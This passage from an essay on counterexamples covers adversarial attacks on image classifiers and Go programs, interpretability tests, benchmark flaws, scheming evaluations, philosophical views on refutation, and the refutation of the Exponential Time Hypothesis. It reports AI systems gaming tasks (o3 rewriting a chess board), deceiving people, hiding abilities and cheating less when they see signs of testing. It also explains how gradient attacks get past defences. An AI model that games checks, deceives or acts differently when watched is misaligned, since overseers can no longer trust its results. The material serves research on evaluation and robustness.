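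In the worst-affected layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only eight or nine of the autoencoder's twenty strongest features in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about two. The transcoder kept sixteen or seventeen after a single synonym replacement. Ladner and Althoff then retrained an autoencoder to stay accurate across a region of activations around each sentence, including those that synonyms produce. Using a program that can prove limits on a network's error, they showed that retraining cut the upper bound on the gap between the autoencoder and GPT-2 by about 90 per cent.

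The repair did not make the features stable. The program could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top twenty features when the wording changed. GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction after 21 per cent of the single-word substitutions, so an accurate interpretation would sometimes have to change too. The retrained autoencoder is a constructive result because it provably follows the network more closely, but this does not establish whether an auditor could rely on its features.

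Some interpretations survived hard tests. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream that records which name came first passed the test that the MLP direction failed, and a second group that had good reason to look for faults got almost the same result. The circuit that people had worked out by hand for the same task gave the full model's answer on 99 per cent of new prompts. But the original analysis needed correcting. It had identified a few attention heads, components that move information between words, as the source of the name-order signal. When Wu and colleagues patched the two most important heads in one layer together, the model gave the intended answer less than 20 per cent of the time. They concluded that the signal is spread over all the heads in that layer.

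There is less evidence that interpretations help people do something they could not do otherwise. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. To measure that, the organisers would need a baseline, such as a team with the same access but no interpretability tools.

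## Testing defences and evaluations with adversarial cases

Developers can defend a network against attacks and test its behaviour even if they can't fully explain what it computes. When they rely on a defence, they assume that no input of a certain kind can get past it, and when they rely on an evaluation, they assume that any system that passes has the ability being tested, or lacks the fault. People trying to break defences and evaluations have found counterexamples to many claims of both kinds.

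### Small changes to a picture

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines one for an image x as an image x′ that is close to x but that the classifier labels incorrectly. A common rule lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two images look the same to a person.

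Many tiny changes to an input can together change a classifier's answer. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker can lower every number with a positive weight by 0.031 and raise every number with a negative weight by the same amount. This reduces the total by up to 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.95, which is enough to change the answer for a photograph with a total of 0.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02.

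In a deep network, the attacker finds the right changes from the gradient, which gives the effect of each number in the image on the classifier's error. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

where y is the correct label, L is the error, α is a small step size, and Proj brings back any number that has moved beyond the limit.

A designer usually knows the existing attacks and picks a defence that stops them, so success against those attacks is weak evidence that the defence will stop new ones. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several detectors that had caught attacks generated for undefended classifiers. New attacks designed to evade the detectors succeeded with only small changes to the images, and combining detectors barely helped.

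### Nine defences, then thirteen more

Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers claimed their defences held against an attacker with full access to the network, but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and his co-authors call obfuscated gradients, where the design deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

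For example, a defence might round every number in an image to the nearest tenth before the network classifies the image. After a tiny change, 0.42 still rounds to 0.4, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it fails. But rounding leaves the image almost unchanged, so the attacker can run the defended network as normal and ignore the rounding only when calculating the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. Other defences make random changes to the image, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

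With such methods, the three researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Under attack, the six classifiers got between 0 and 9 per cent of images right, and the seventh got 55 per cent. The researchers left out only two defences with proofs and one that made a weaker claim, so the count is a fair measure of the conference's unproven defences that year.

They also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. For example, random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none, or the attack does no better when it is allowed to change the image more. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a defence without the warning signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that some defences obfuscate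 gradients without showing the signs, so the list isn't a conclusive test.

By 2020, designers tested nearly every new defence of their own with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they tried, most of which were no more robust than a baseline model. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail, but they reported every defence they chose. All but one of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

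The designers' own attacks had failed for several reasons. Some designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had used an attack that maximised a proxy that didn't correspond to success, so even a perfect optimiser would have missed the adversarial examples. Some defences had many parts but depended on only one or two, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked those. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' and used only well-known tools, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

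### Adversarial training and certificates

The most successful of the nine defences from 2018 was adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples made against itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average error on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst error an attacker can cause:

min over θ of average [ max over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

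where δ is the change to the image. In practice, projected gradient descent finds an approximate worst case at each step. Athalye and his co-authors' attacks left a network trained in this way with 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network gets about 95 per cent of the unaltered photographs right. The attacks did not contradict the designers' claims, and the designers had already checked for all five warning signs. But the training gives only limited protection against changes measured in a different way.

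A defence that survives one attack may still fail against a better one. A certificate rules this out for a particular image by proving that no permitted change to it can alter the classifier's answer. In the simple cat classifier, no attacker can shift the total by more than about 0.95, so a photograph with a total of 1.2 will certainly still be classified as a cat. For a deep network, a program can calculate similar limits layer by layer, but these are often too loose to prove anything, so an image without a certificate may still be safe.

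Randomised smoothing scales better. The classifier looks at many copies of an image with random noise added and gives the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if this answer has a probability p of more than one half, it can't change unless the image moves by at least

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is the ordinary straight-line distance between images. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. Since p has to be estimated from samples, the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence and not with certainty.

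A certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, and it covers only one image and one kind of change, so it may give no protection against someone who rotates the photograph. The changes it covers can also be very small. Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a set of large photographs, at a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over a typical image of that size, this distance changes each number by about 0.0013. Attacks and certificates are useful together because they give upper and lower limits, respectively, on a classifier's accuracy against the worst permitted change.

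Accuracy under attack has improved slowly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent on CIFAR-10 against a standard set of strong attacks, under the same limit on changes to the images as in 2018. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise this to at most about 90 per cent. People did no better than that in a small trial, partly because some altered images no longer matched their labels.

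Researchers were still refining adversarial training and checking for masked gradients in 2026. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) introduces a variant and tests it by lengthening the attack from 10 steps to as many as 500. Two earlier methods lost accuracy sharply as the attack lengthened, while the new method remained more accurate than its rivals. These drops are a good reason to distrust results from short attacks, but surviving a longer standard attack is still weaker evidence of robustness than surviving an attack that an outsider designs for the new method.

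### How a weak player beat KataGo

Image classifiers make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so their weakness to attacks might come from a lack of ability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this idea on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which might be expected to expose its weaknesses. It chooses each move with a neural network and a search, which is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

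Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a player optimised only to beat one particular opponent. It started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99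 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Training the second adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and amateurs can beat the adversary. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. These wins refute the claim that a program far stronger than any human on average has no weakness a human could exploit.

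KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but training it further restored much of its strength. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The table's results come from both papers, except the 27 per cent figure, which is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the second.

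| Version of KataGo or similar program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, not hardened | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, not hardened | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, hardened | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, hardened | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, hardened | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023, hardened | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
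| May 2024, hardened | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. Each attacker's win rate is a lower limit on how exploitable a program is, because a better attacker might win more often. The win rate rose from 27 to 56 per cent between December 2023 and May 2024, but the attackers were different, so the rise doesn't show that hardening backfired.

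In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, but not the next one. The new attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human defender. Training the new attacker took less than 5 per cent as much computing power as training the defended program. The defence did help, since the new attacker won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, while the original adversary had won nearly every game at that level.

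KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness arises because convolutional networks like KataGo's judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local rule that fails on large groups. To test this, the researchers trained a strong player that used a vision transformer instead, and the same attack beat it. They now suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents with its own blind spots. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so the defence might work if varied attacks could be found with less computing power.

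In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became another human to beat KataGo, but in a different way. He lost the first of three games and won the other two, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game he kept the position simple and protected his lead. The match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength under those terms, but provides little evidence about whether the ring trick still works.

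### Wrong answer keys and remembered questions

A benchmark, an evaluation with a fixed set of questions and an answer key, can mark a correct answer as wrong even if nobody attacks it. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve language models took a set of medical tests, and all twelve missed the same 107 questions. One question refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. In a third, a typing error has garbled the keyed answer. On each of these questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differs from the key, so the question may be faulty. But models with similar training can also share a mistake, and no clinician reviewed the questions, so the paper only recommends that someone check them.

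A model may also do well because the questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match a popular test of school arithmetic. Several families of models did worse on the new problems than on the old ones, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

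Errors in a test's answer key can help reveal contamination. If the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a model that always answers correctly scores 950. A model that scores 970 must have given at least 20 wrong answers that match the key. It may have memorised the key, or it may share misconceptions with the people who wrote the key.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Some benchmarks are built from cases that models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each group of four similar questions began with a seed question. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models, given four tries each, answered it wrong at least once. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple and relatable,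 and that a failure would look absurd.

The effect of this selection on a score depends on why the models failed. Suppose two models each score 95 per cent on a large pool of questions. For each model, a designer keeps only the questions that it misses at least once in four tries. The first model has a 95 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, and its errors are random. It will miss about 19 per cent of the questions at least once, but will still score about 95 per cent on them when tested again. The second model always misses the same 5 per cent of the questions and answers the rest correctly, so it will score zero on the questions the designer keeps.

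A score on Humanity's First Exam therefore does not estimate how often a model fails on everyday questions. Comparisons between models also need care, because a consistent weakness could put a question on the exam only if one of the five screening models had it.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and similar questions. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The stricter scoring explains some of the drop. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with random errors, gets four out of four right about 89 per cent of the time, so a drop to 86 per cent doesn't show that small changes in a question confuse the best models.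 The drop still matters to anyone who needs the right answer every time. Pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. The earlier Inverse Scaling Prize also paid for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

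Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its organisers rejected any question that a leading AI model could answer, so the low scores at its release in early 2025 were partly a result of the design (University of Sydney, 2026).

Filters like these also increase the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 20 questions in a pool of 1,000 have wrong keys, and a model answers 90 per cent of the other 980 correctly. It fails 98 questions with correct keys and, if it gives the true answers, all 20 with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys rises from 2 per cent in the pool to 17 per cent among the failures. For a model that answers 99 per cent of the 980 correctly, it rises to about two thirds. As models improve, the questions they fail therefore need more careful checking.

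### Bad behaviour without a comparison

Evaluations of a model's conduct are harder to interpret because there is no answer key. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming is the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded and analysed every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. He found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs.

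Some scheming studies have the same gap. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did worse than when they told it to answer correctly. They presented this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but we would also expect it from a model that follows instructions. In the well-known story of GPT-4 deceiving a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit, a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

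Definitions can also be too broad. Some unexpected moves counted as hacking in the experiments where models played chess against Stockfish, although an unexpected move may just be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding of hacking for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, compared with 8 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

They suggest adding a comparison to studies in which a model has to choose between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down. Researchers could give the model equally contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as telling it to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If the model switches between the two instructions just as often, the behaviour comes from the conflict rather than from a tendency to avoid shutdown.

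How much these criticisms matter depends on the claim. One authentic case of unprompted deception refutes the claim that a model never deceives anyone, even without a control group. A study in which a model concealed insider trading called its result an existence proof. A claim about what a model tends to do needs a rate, a description of the circumstances and a comparison. Perfect behaviour is a poor standard of comparison, since a model that makes random mistakes will also fall short of it. Vaid's later experiments on cheating agents used a better one, the rate at which agents cheated after seeing only honest work.

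In one study, models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary conversations, but this doesn't show that a model recognises when it is being tested itself or acts on that knowledge. Summerfield's team points out that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. A more direct experiment changes only the evidence that the model is being tested, as peralice did with the added prompt line that made Fable 5.2 cheat far less often.

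## Checking a counterexample and deciding how to respond

A counterexample can be as faulty as the proposal it targets, and a researcher who accepts a faulty one may abandon a good method. For example, Summerfield's team argued that some reported cases of scheming may only show a model following instructions. Before changing a claim, the researcher should check that the counterexample meets the claim's conditions, that it is coherent, that the verdict on it is right, and that it doesn't depend on incidental details.

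### Four checks

The conditions come first because they are usually the easiest to check. For example, an attack that changes a picture by more than a defence's stated limit may be worrying, but it doesn't contradict the designers' claim. It was unclear whether the bomb case against functional decision theory met the theory's conditions until a later version specified what the simulated agent sees.

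The case must also be possible. Christiano's story about an atom-by-atom simulation failed this check, and Schwarz doubts that Egan's psychopath button passes it. If someone has built the case, as with the burning boat, nobody needs to argue that it is possible.

The next check is whether the claim's conclusion is false in the proposed counterexample. The boat clearly failed to finish its race, but when twelve language models all give the same "wrong" answer to a medical question, the answer key may be wrong.

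Finally, the breaker should vary the details of the counterexample to find out how large a fix is needed. KataGo's first adversary and the ring attack both refute the claim that KataGo has no exploitable weakness. Blocking early passes was enough to stop the first adversary, but the ring attack kept returning in new forms and needs a much deeper fix. In the natural latents case, the error ratio had no upper limit, so raising the bound from nine to twenty would not have made the theorem true.

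### The theory or the verdict

The third check causes the most trouble in philosophy. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues that a counterexample cannot refute a philosophical theory by itself. Scientists derive predictions from a theory T together with auxiliary assumptions A, so a failed prediction P shows only that something in the combination is false:

(T and A) → P
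not P
therefore, not T or not A

Copernicus's opponents argued that if the Earth moved around the Sun, the stars would appear to shift over the year, and nobody saw them shift. The Earth does move around the Sun, but their argument wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible to the naked eye. By contrast, astronomers could count Galileo's discovery of moons around Jupiter against Ptolemy's system because he had already persuaded them that his telescope was reliable.

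Mizrahi applies the same reasoning to Gettier's case. If knowledge is justified true belief and people's judgements about imagined cases are a good guide to knowledge, then people should judge that Smith has knowledge. They judge that he doesn't, so either the definition is wrong or their judgements are a poor guide. Mizrahi thinks philosophers haven't given good reasons to trust such judgements, and cites studies in which these judgements vary between cultures. He adds that even if this is the best method available, it may still be a poor one.

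A philosopher who is certain that Smith lacks knowledge can reply that no auxiliary assumption is needed, since the definition alone implies that Smith has knowledge. This is correct, but they can't be more confident that the definition is false than they are that Smith lacks knowledge.

Outside philosophy, researchers can often test the auxiliary assumption separately. Harwood and Gillen checked their program by repeating the calculation with more digits. Binder's group tested a check for saliency maps and found that noise passes it.

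### When a theory can outweigh a counterexample

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, compares intuitions with Galileo's telescope. Galileo could point the telescope at a distant mountain, then walk there to check what he had seen, but we have no similar way to test intuitions. The philosopher Ernest Sosa objected that we can't test perception as a whole either. Weatherson replies that we can at least check sight against touch.

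Weatherson judges a theory by whether it contradicts few strong intuitions, avoids unacceptable general consequences, picks out something that matters for other theories, and is simple. People once counted whales as fish because they live in water, but later classified them by more important similarities. They could have made that correction without learning anything new about whales. Similarly, Weatherson thinks it possible, "although perhaps not likely", that justified true belief is such a good theory of knowledge that we should keep it and give up our verdict that Smith, in Gettier's counterexample, lacks knowledge. A counterexample counts for less if the intuition is weak, if the case is bizarre, or if we can explain why it misleads us. Moral philosophers already reason this way about utilitarianism, which they rarely abandon over a single uncomfortable case.

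Timothy Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, takes the suggestion seriously but sets a high standard for it. A defender of justified true belief would have to identify the mental shortcut that misleads us, show independently that we use it, and explain how it produces the verdict on Smith. They would also have to explain why the word "know" refers to justified true belief rather than to something that fits our verdicts. Williamson knows of no promising attempt. He also objects to the theory on other grounds. For example, we say that animals and small children know things, although it seems out of place to ask whether their beliefs are justified. He also reports that better-controlled experiments have mostly found that laypeople and philosophers agree about thought experiments.

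A defender of causal decision theory could use Weatherson's argument against Egan's button case, since the case is strange and the theory is simple. The argument wouldn't help the designer of the boat race, because the boat didn't finish even though the reward was also simple.

### Methods that one mistake can ruin

The philosophers Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg call a method error-fragile if a single mistake can be disastrous. *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* (Williamson 2018) applies the term to discarding a theory for good after one accepted counterexample. Suppose a theory is true, and each attempt to refute it has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly succeeding. The theory then has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving 20 independent attempts, and about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 60.

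If a second person independently checks each apparent refutation, and also wrongly accepts 5 per cent of them, the chance that a true theory survives 20 mistaken refutations rises to 95 per cent. This works only if the two people's mistakes are unrelated. In *Heuristics* (2023), Williamson argues that nearly everyone relies on the same rules of thumb, and therefore makes the same mistakes. One such rule is that small changes don't matter. For example, we assume that a friend who wasn't bald yesterday isn't bald today, although he has lost a few hairs. If we apply the rule to every hair in turn, it implies that he will never go bald. A true theory on which he becomes bald at some exact point may therefore seem plainly wrong to almost everyone, and asking more people won't reveal the mistake.

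Williamson's alternative is to build simplified models and compare them. A standard model of foxes and rabbits uses two equations to describe how fast each population grows or shrinks, given the current size of both. It ignores weather, vegetation and hunters, and allows a population of 199.5 rabbits. It was always false as a universal law, but it explains why the two populations keep rising and falling out of step. In this approach, "what displaces a model is a better model", which should handle the old model's counterexamples and reproduce its successes.

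Building a model, even a very simple one, can also produce a counterexample. Suppose someone accepts a statement if and only if it is at least 95 per cent likely. In Williamson's model lottery, one of 100,000 tickets wins. The winning number has a 95 per cent chance of being at least 5,001 and a 95 per cent chance of being at most 95,000, so this person accepts both statements. But the chance that both are true is only 90 per cent, so they don't accept the combination. This is a counterexample to the idea that a reasonable person can use this threshold and still accept everything that follows from what they accept.

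There is a good case for letting counterexamples alone settle some questions. Williamson agrees that a proved counterexample is decisive in mathematics. Rare exceptions also matter in security. A description of a classifier that is right for 99.9 per cent of pictures may be excellent science, but an attacker will look for the others. A better model can also be very hard to find, and people who keep a broken defence until someone invents a better one remain exposed. Comparing models on several points also lets the builder decide which points matter most. Williamson admits that when he weighs up pros and cons, he notices how easily he could manipulate the result. For messy subjects such as knowledge, he recommends using both counterexamples and model comparison, and trusting the result more when they agree.

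### Four responses from Lakatos

If a case passes the checks, the builder has to respond to it. The pupils in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* try four responses to the nested cubes, a counterexample to Euler's formula (vertices minus edges plus faces is 2).

One response to a counterexample is monster-barring, such as redefining "polyhedron" so that nested cubes don't count. Jack Spencer's defence of causal decision theory is similar. But excluding a case is not always evasive. Christiano and his co-authors openly excluded ambiguous thefts when they defined the problem, and they left the breaker plenty of cases to use.

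Another response is to restrict the claim to cases where it seems likely to hold. Euler's formula holds for convex solids, which have no dents, holes or hollows. But this restriction also excludes many solids that obey the formula, such as an L-shaped block, which has a dent but still gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives up generality in a similar way, since its guarantee covers only two policies.

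Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that fails and make it a condition of the theorem. The proof of Euler's formula removes one face of the solid and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This can't be done with the nested cubes, because the inner surface is separate from the outer one. Restricting the theorem to solids that can be flattened this way excludes the nested cubes and keeps the L-shaped block. Lorell did something similar for natural latents by switching to a measure of error for which the broken step is valid.

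The new theorem about solids is still false. If we put a small cube in the middle of a larger cube's top face, the result can be flattened, but it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The proof had also assumed that a line between two corners of a face always cuts the face in two, which fails here because the exposed part of the top face is a ring. The theorem needs a second condition to exclude ring-shaped faces.

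The last option is to give up the claim, as Christiano eventually did with iterated amplification.

### Telling a repair from a patch

A patch excludes the known counterexample but few others. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about finite lists of policies failed for any list of exactly two. Requiring at least three policies would exclude those lists, but the theorem would still fail for some longer ones. Suppose a robot chooses once between cleaning the study and cleaning the kitchen, and the three policies are to choose the study always, half the time, or never. Any proxy that distinguishes between the rooms ranks these policies in the same order as the true reward or in the opposite order, so the theorem fails. The published correction excludes lists of policies whose visit frequencies all lie on one line, which rules out this list and every list of two.

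Williamson compares patching with overfitting, in which a scientist chooses a curve so flexible that it passes through every measurement, including the wrong ones. Suppose the true relation is y = x, and someone measures 1, 2 and 4 at x = 1, 2 and 3, so the last value is 1 too high. A quadratic curve passes through all three points, but it predicts 46 at x = 10. The best-fitting straight line misses every point but predicts about 14, much closer to the true value of 10. The visible gaps between the line and the points might also prompt someone to check the measurements.

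Williamson thinks the same thing happened to definitions of knowledge after Gettier. When a critic found a case that a definition wrongly counted as knowledge, philosophers added a requirement, and when a definition wrongly excluded a case, they added an alternative condition. Each change tended to create problems elsewhere, and the definitions kept getting longer without reaching a stable form. He compares this to Ptolemaic astronomers adding another small circle to their model whenever a planet wasn't where the model predicted.

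Making a theory more complicated is sometimes worth it, though. Logicians used to work out whether a sentence containing "not" or "and" was true from whether its parts were true. This doesn't work for "possibly". "Napoleon won at Waterloo" and "5 is more than 6" are both false, but only the first is possibly true. Rudolf Carnap solved this by considering whether a sentence is true in each possible world, and Saul Kripke later added possible worlds to the models used in logic. This one addition handles "possibly" and "necessarily" in every sentence and keeps the old rules for "not" and "and".

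A builder can therefore test a change on cases that did not influence its design, perhaps by asking a colleague to withhold some breaking cases until the change is finished. The change should also preserve what the old version got right. The side-effect penalty that saved the vase on the belt fails this test because it gives the agent no reason to close the door it opened. It also helps if the builder can explain why the original failed. The potential-based reward for the tidying robot passes all these tests, but a rule against tipping the bin would not pass them all.

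### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

By the time someone refutes a claim, other people may have built on it. This happened in October 2026 to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. According to ETH, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for the puzzle needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

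Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's AI produced an algorithm whose running time is about

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

As n grows, this exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for any c. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) implies ETH, so SETH is also false.

OpenAI also published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. Szeider confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the formal statement matches the intended result. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Ryan Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves to help study the proof. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before OpenAI published the proof.

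Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules), far more than any computer could store. The algorithm therefore doesn't help anyone solve real puzzles, but it still counts against ETH, which is a claim about what happens as n grows without limit.

Theorists had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. They would prove that a fast algorithm for some problem B could be converted into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, then conclude from ETH that B has no fast algorithm. The conversion is still valid, but ETH no longer supports the conclusion, which may still be true, as Fortnow points out. Two other popular hypotheses, about a number problem called 3SUM and about finding shortest paths, were refuted in the same month. According to *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness*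 (2026), the chains of argument from such hypotheses are intact "but with no valid source of hardness".

Showing that B is easier than people thought requires the opposite conversion, from B to 3-SAT, without adding too many switches. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that have such a conversion, including finding the largest set of points in a network with no direct links between them. For these problems, the old conclusion is false. But if the chosen points must form a connected network, the natural conversion needs about n log n switches. The exponent is then larger than n, so the method is slower than trying all 2ⁿ sets of points. Fortnow adds that the refutation gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

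Some theorists had tried to protect their results by assuming only that at least one of SETH, the 3SUM hypothesis and the shortest-paths hypothesis was true. That seemed much safer than relying on any one of them, but all three had been disproved by the end of October.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above zero. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this, because its exponent eventually exceeds n to any fixed power below 1. Many of the old results survive with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, ETH ruled out algorithms that find a round trip through a flat network of n points in 2^o(√n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than √n. The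 Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out algorithms that do so in 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) steps.

This looks more like a repair than a patch. The hypothesis is 36 years old, so nobody designed it to avoid this algorithm, and the same proof method recovers a whole family of results. The repair loses some precision because it doesn't capture logarithmic factors in the exponent. The hypothesis is also still a conjecture, and Brunner and colleagues discuss what could replace it if it fails.

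Bill Gasarch's suggestion for 3SUM, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is closer to a patch. The original hypothesis was that no algorithm could improve on n² steps by a fixed power of n, but a new algorithm takes about n^1.9992. Gasarch suggests conjecturing instead that no algorithm can beat n^1.5, at least until an AI finds one that is slightly faster.

Other theorists are looking for different support for the old results. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers some of them, and proves seven more, from another unproved assumption about how hard it is to find groups of mutually linked points. Only a proof that needs no unproved assumption is safe from this kind of refutation. Such proofs are far beyond current techniques for computers in general, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026),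 which studies a restricted kind of circuit instead.

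## Estimating how much progress came from breaking and how much from building

After OpenAI's algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, theorists recovered slightly weaker versions of many results that had depended on it. Dividing the credit between the refutation and the recovery is hard, as it is whenever a breaker and a builder contribute to one result.

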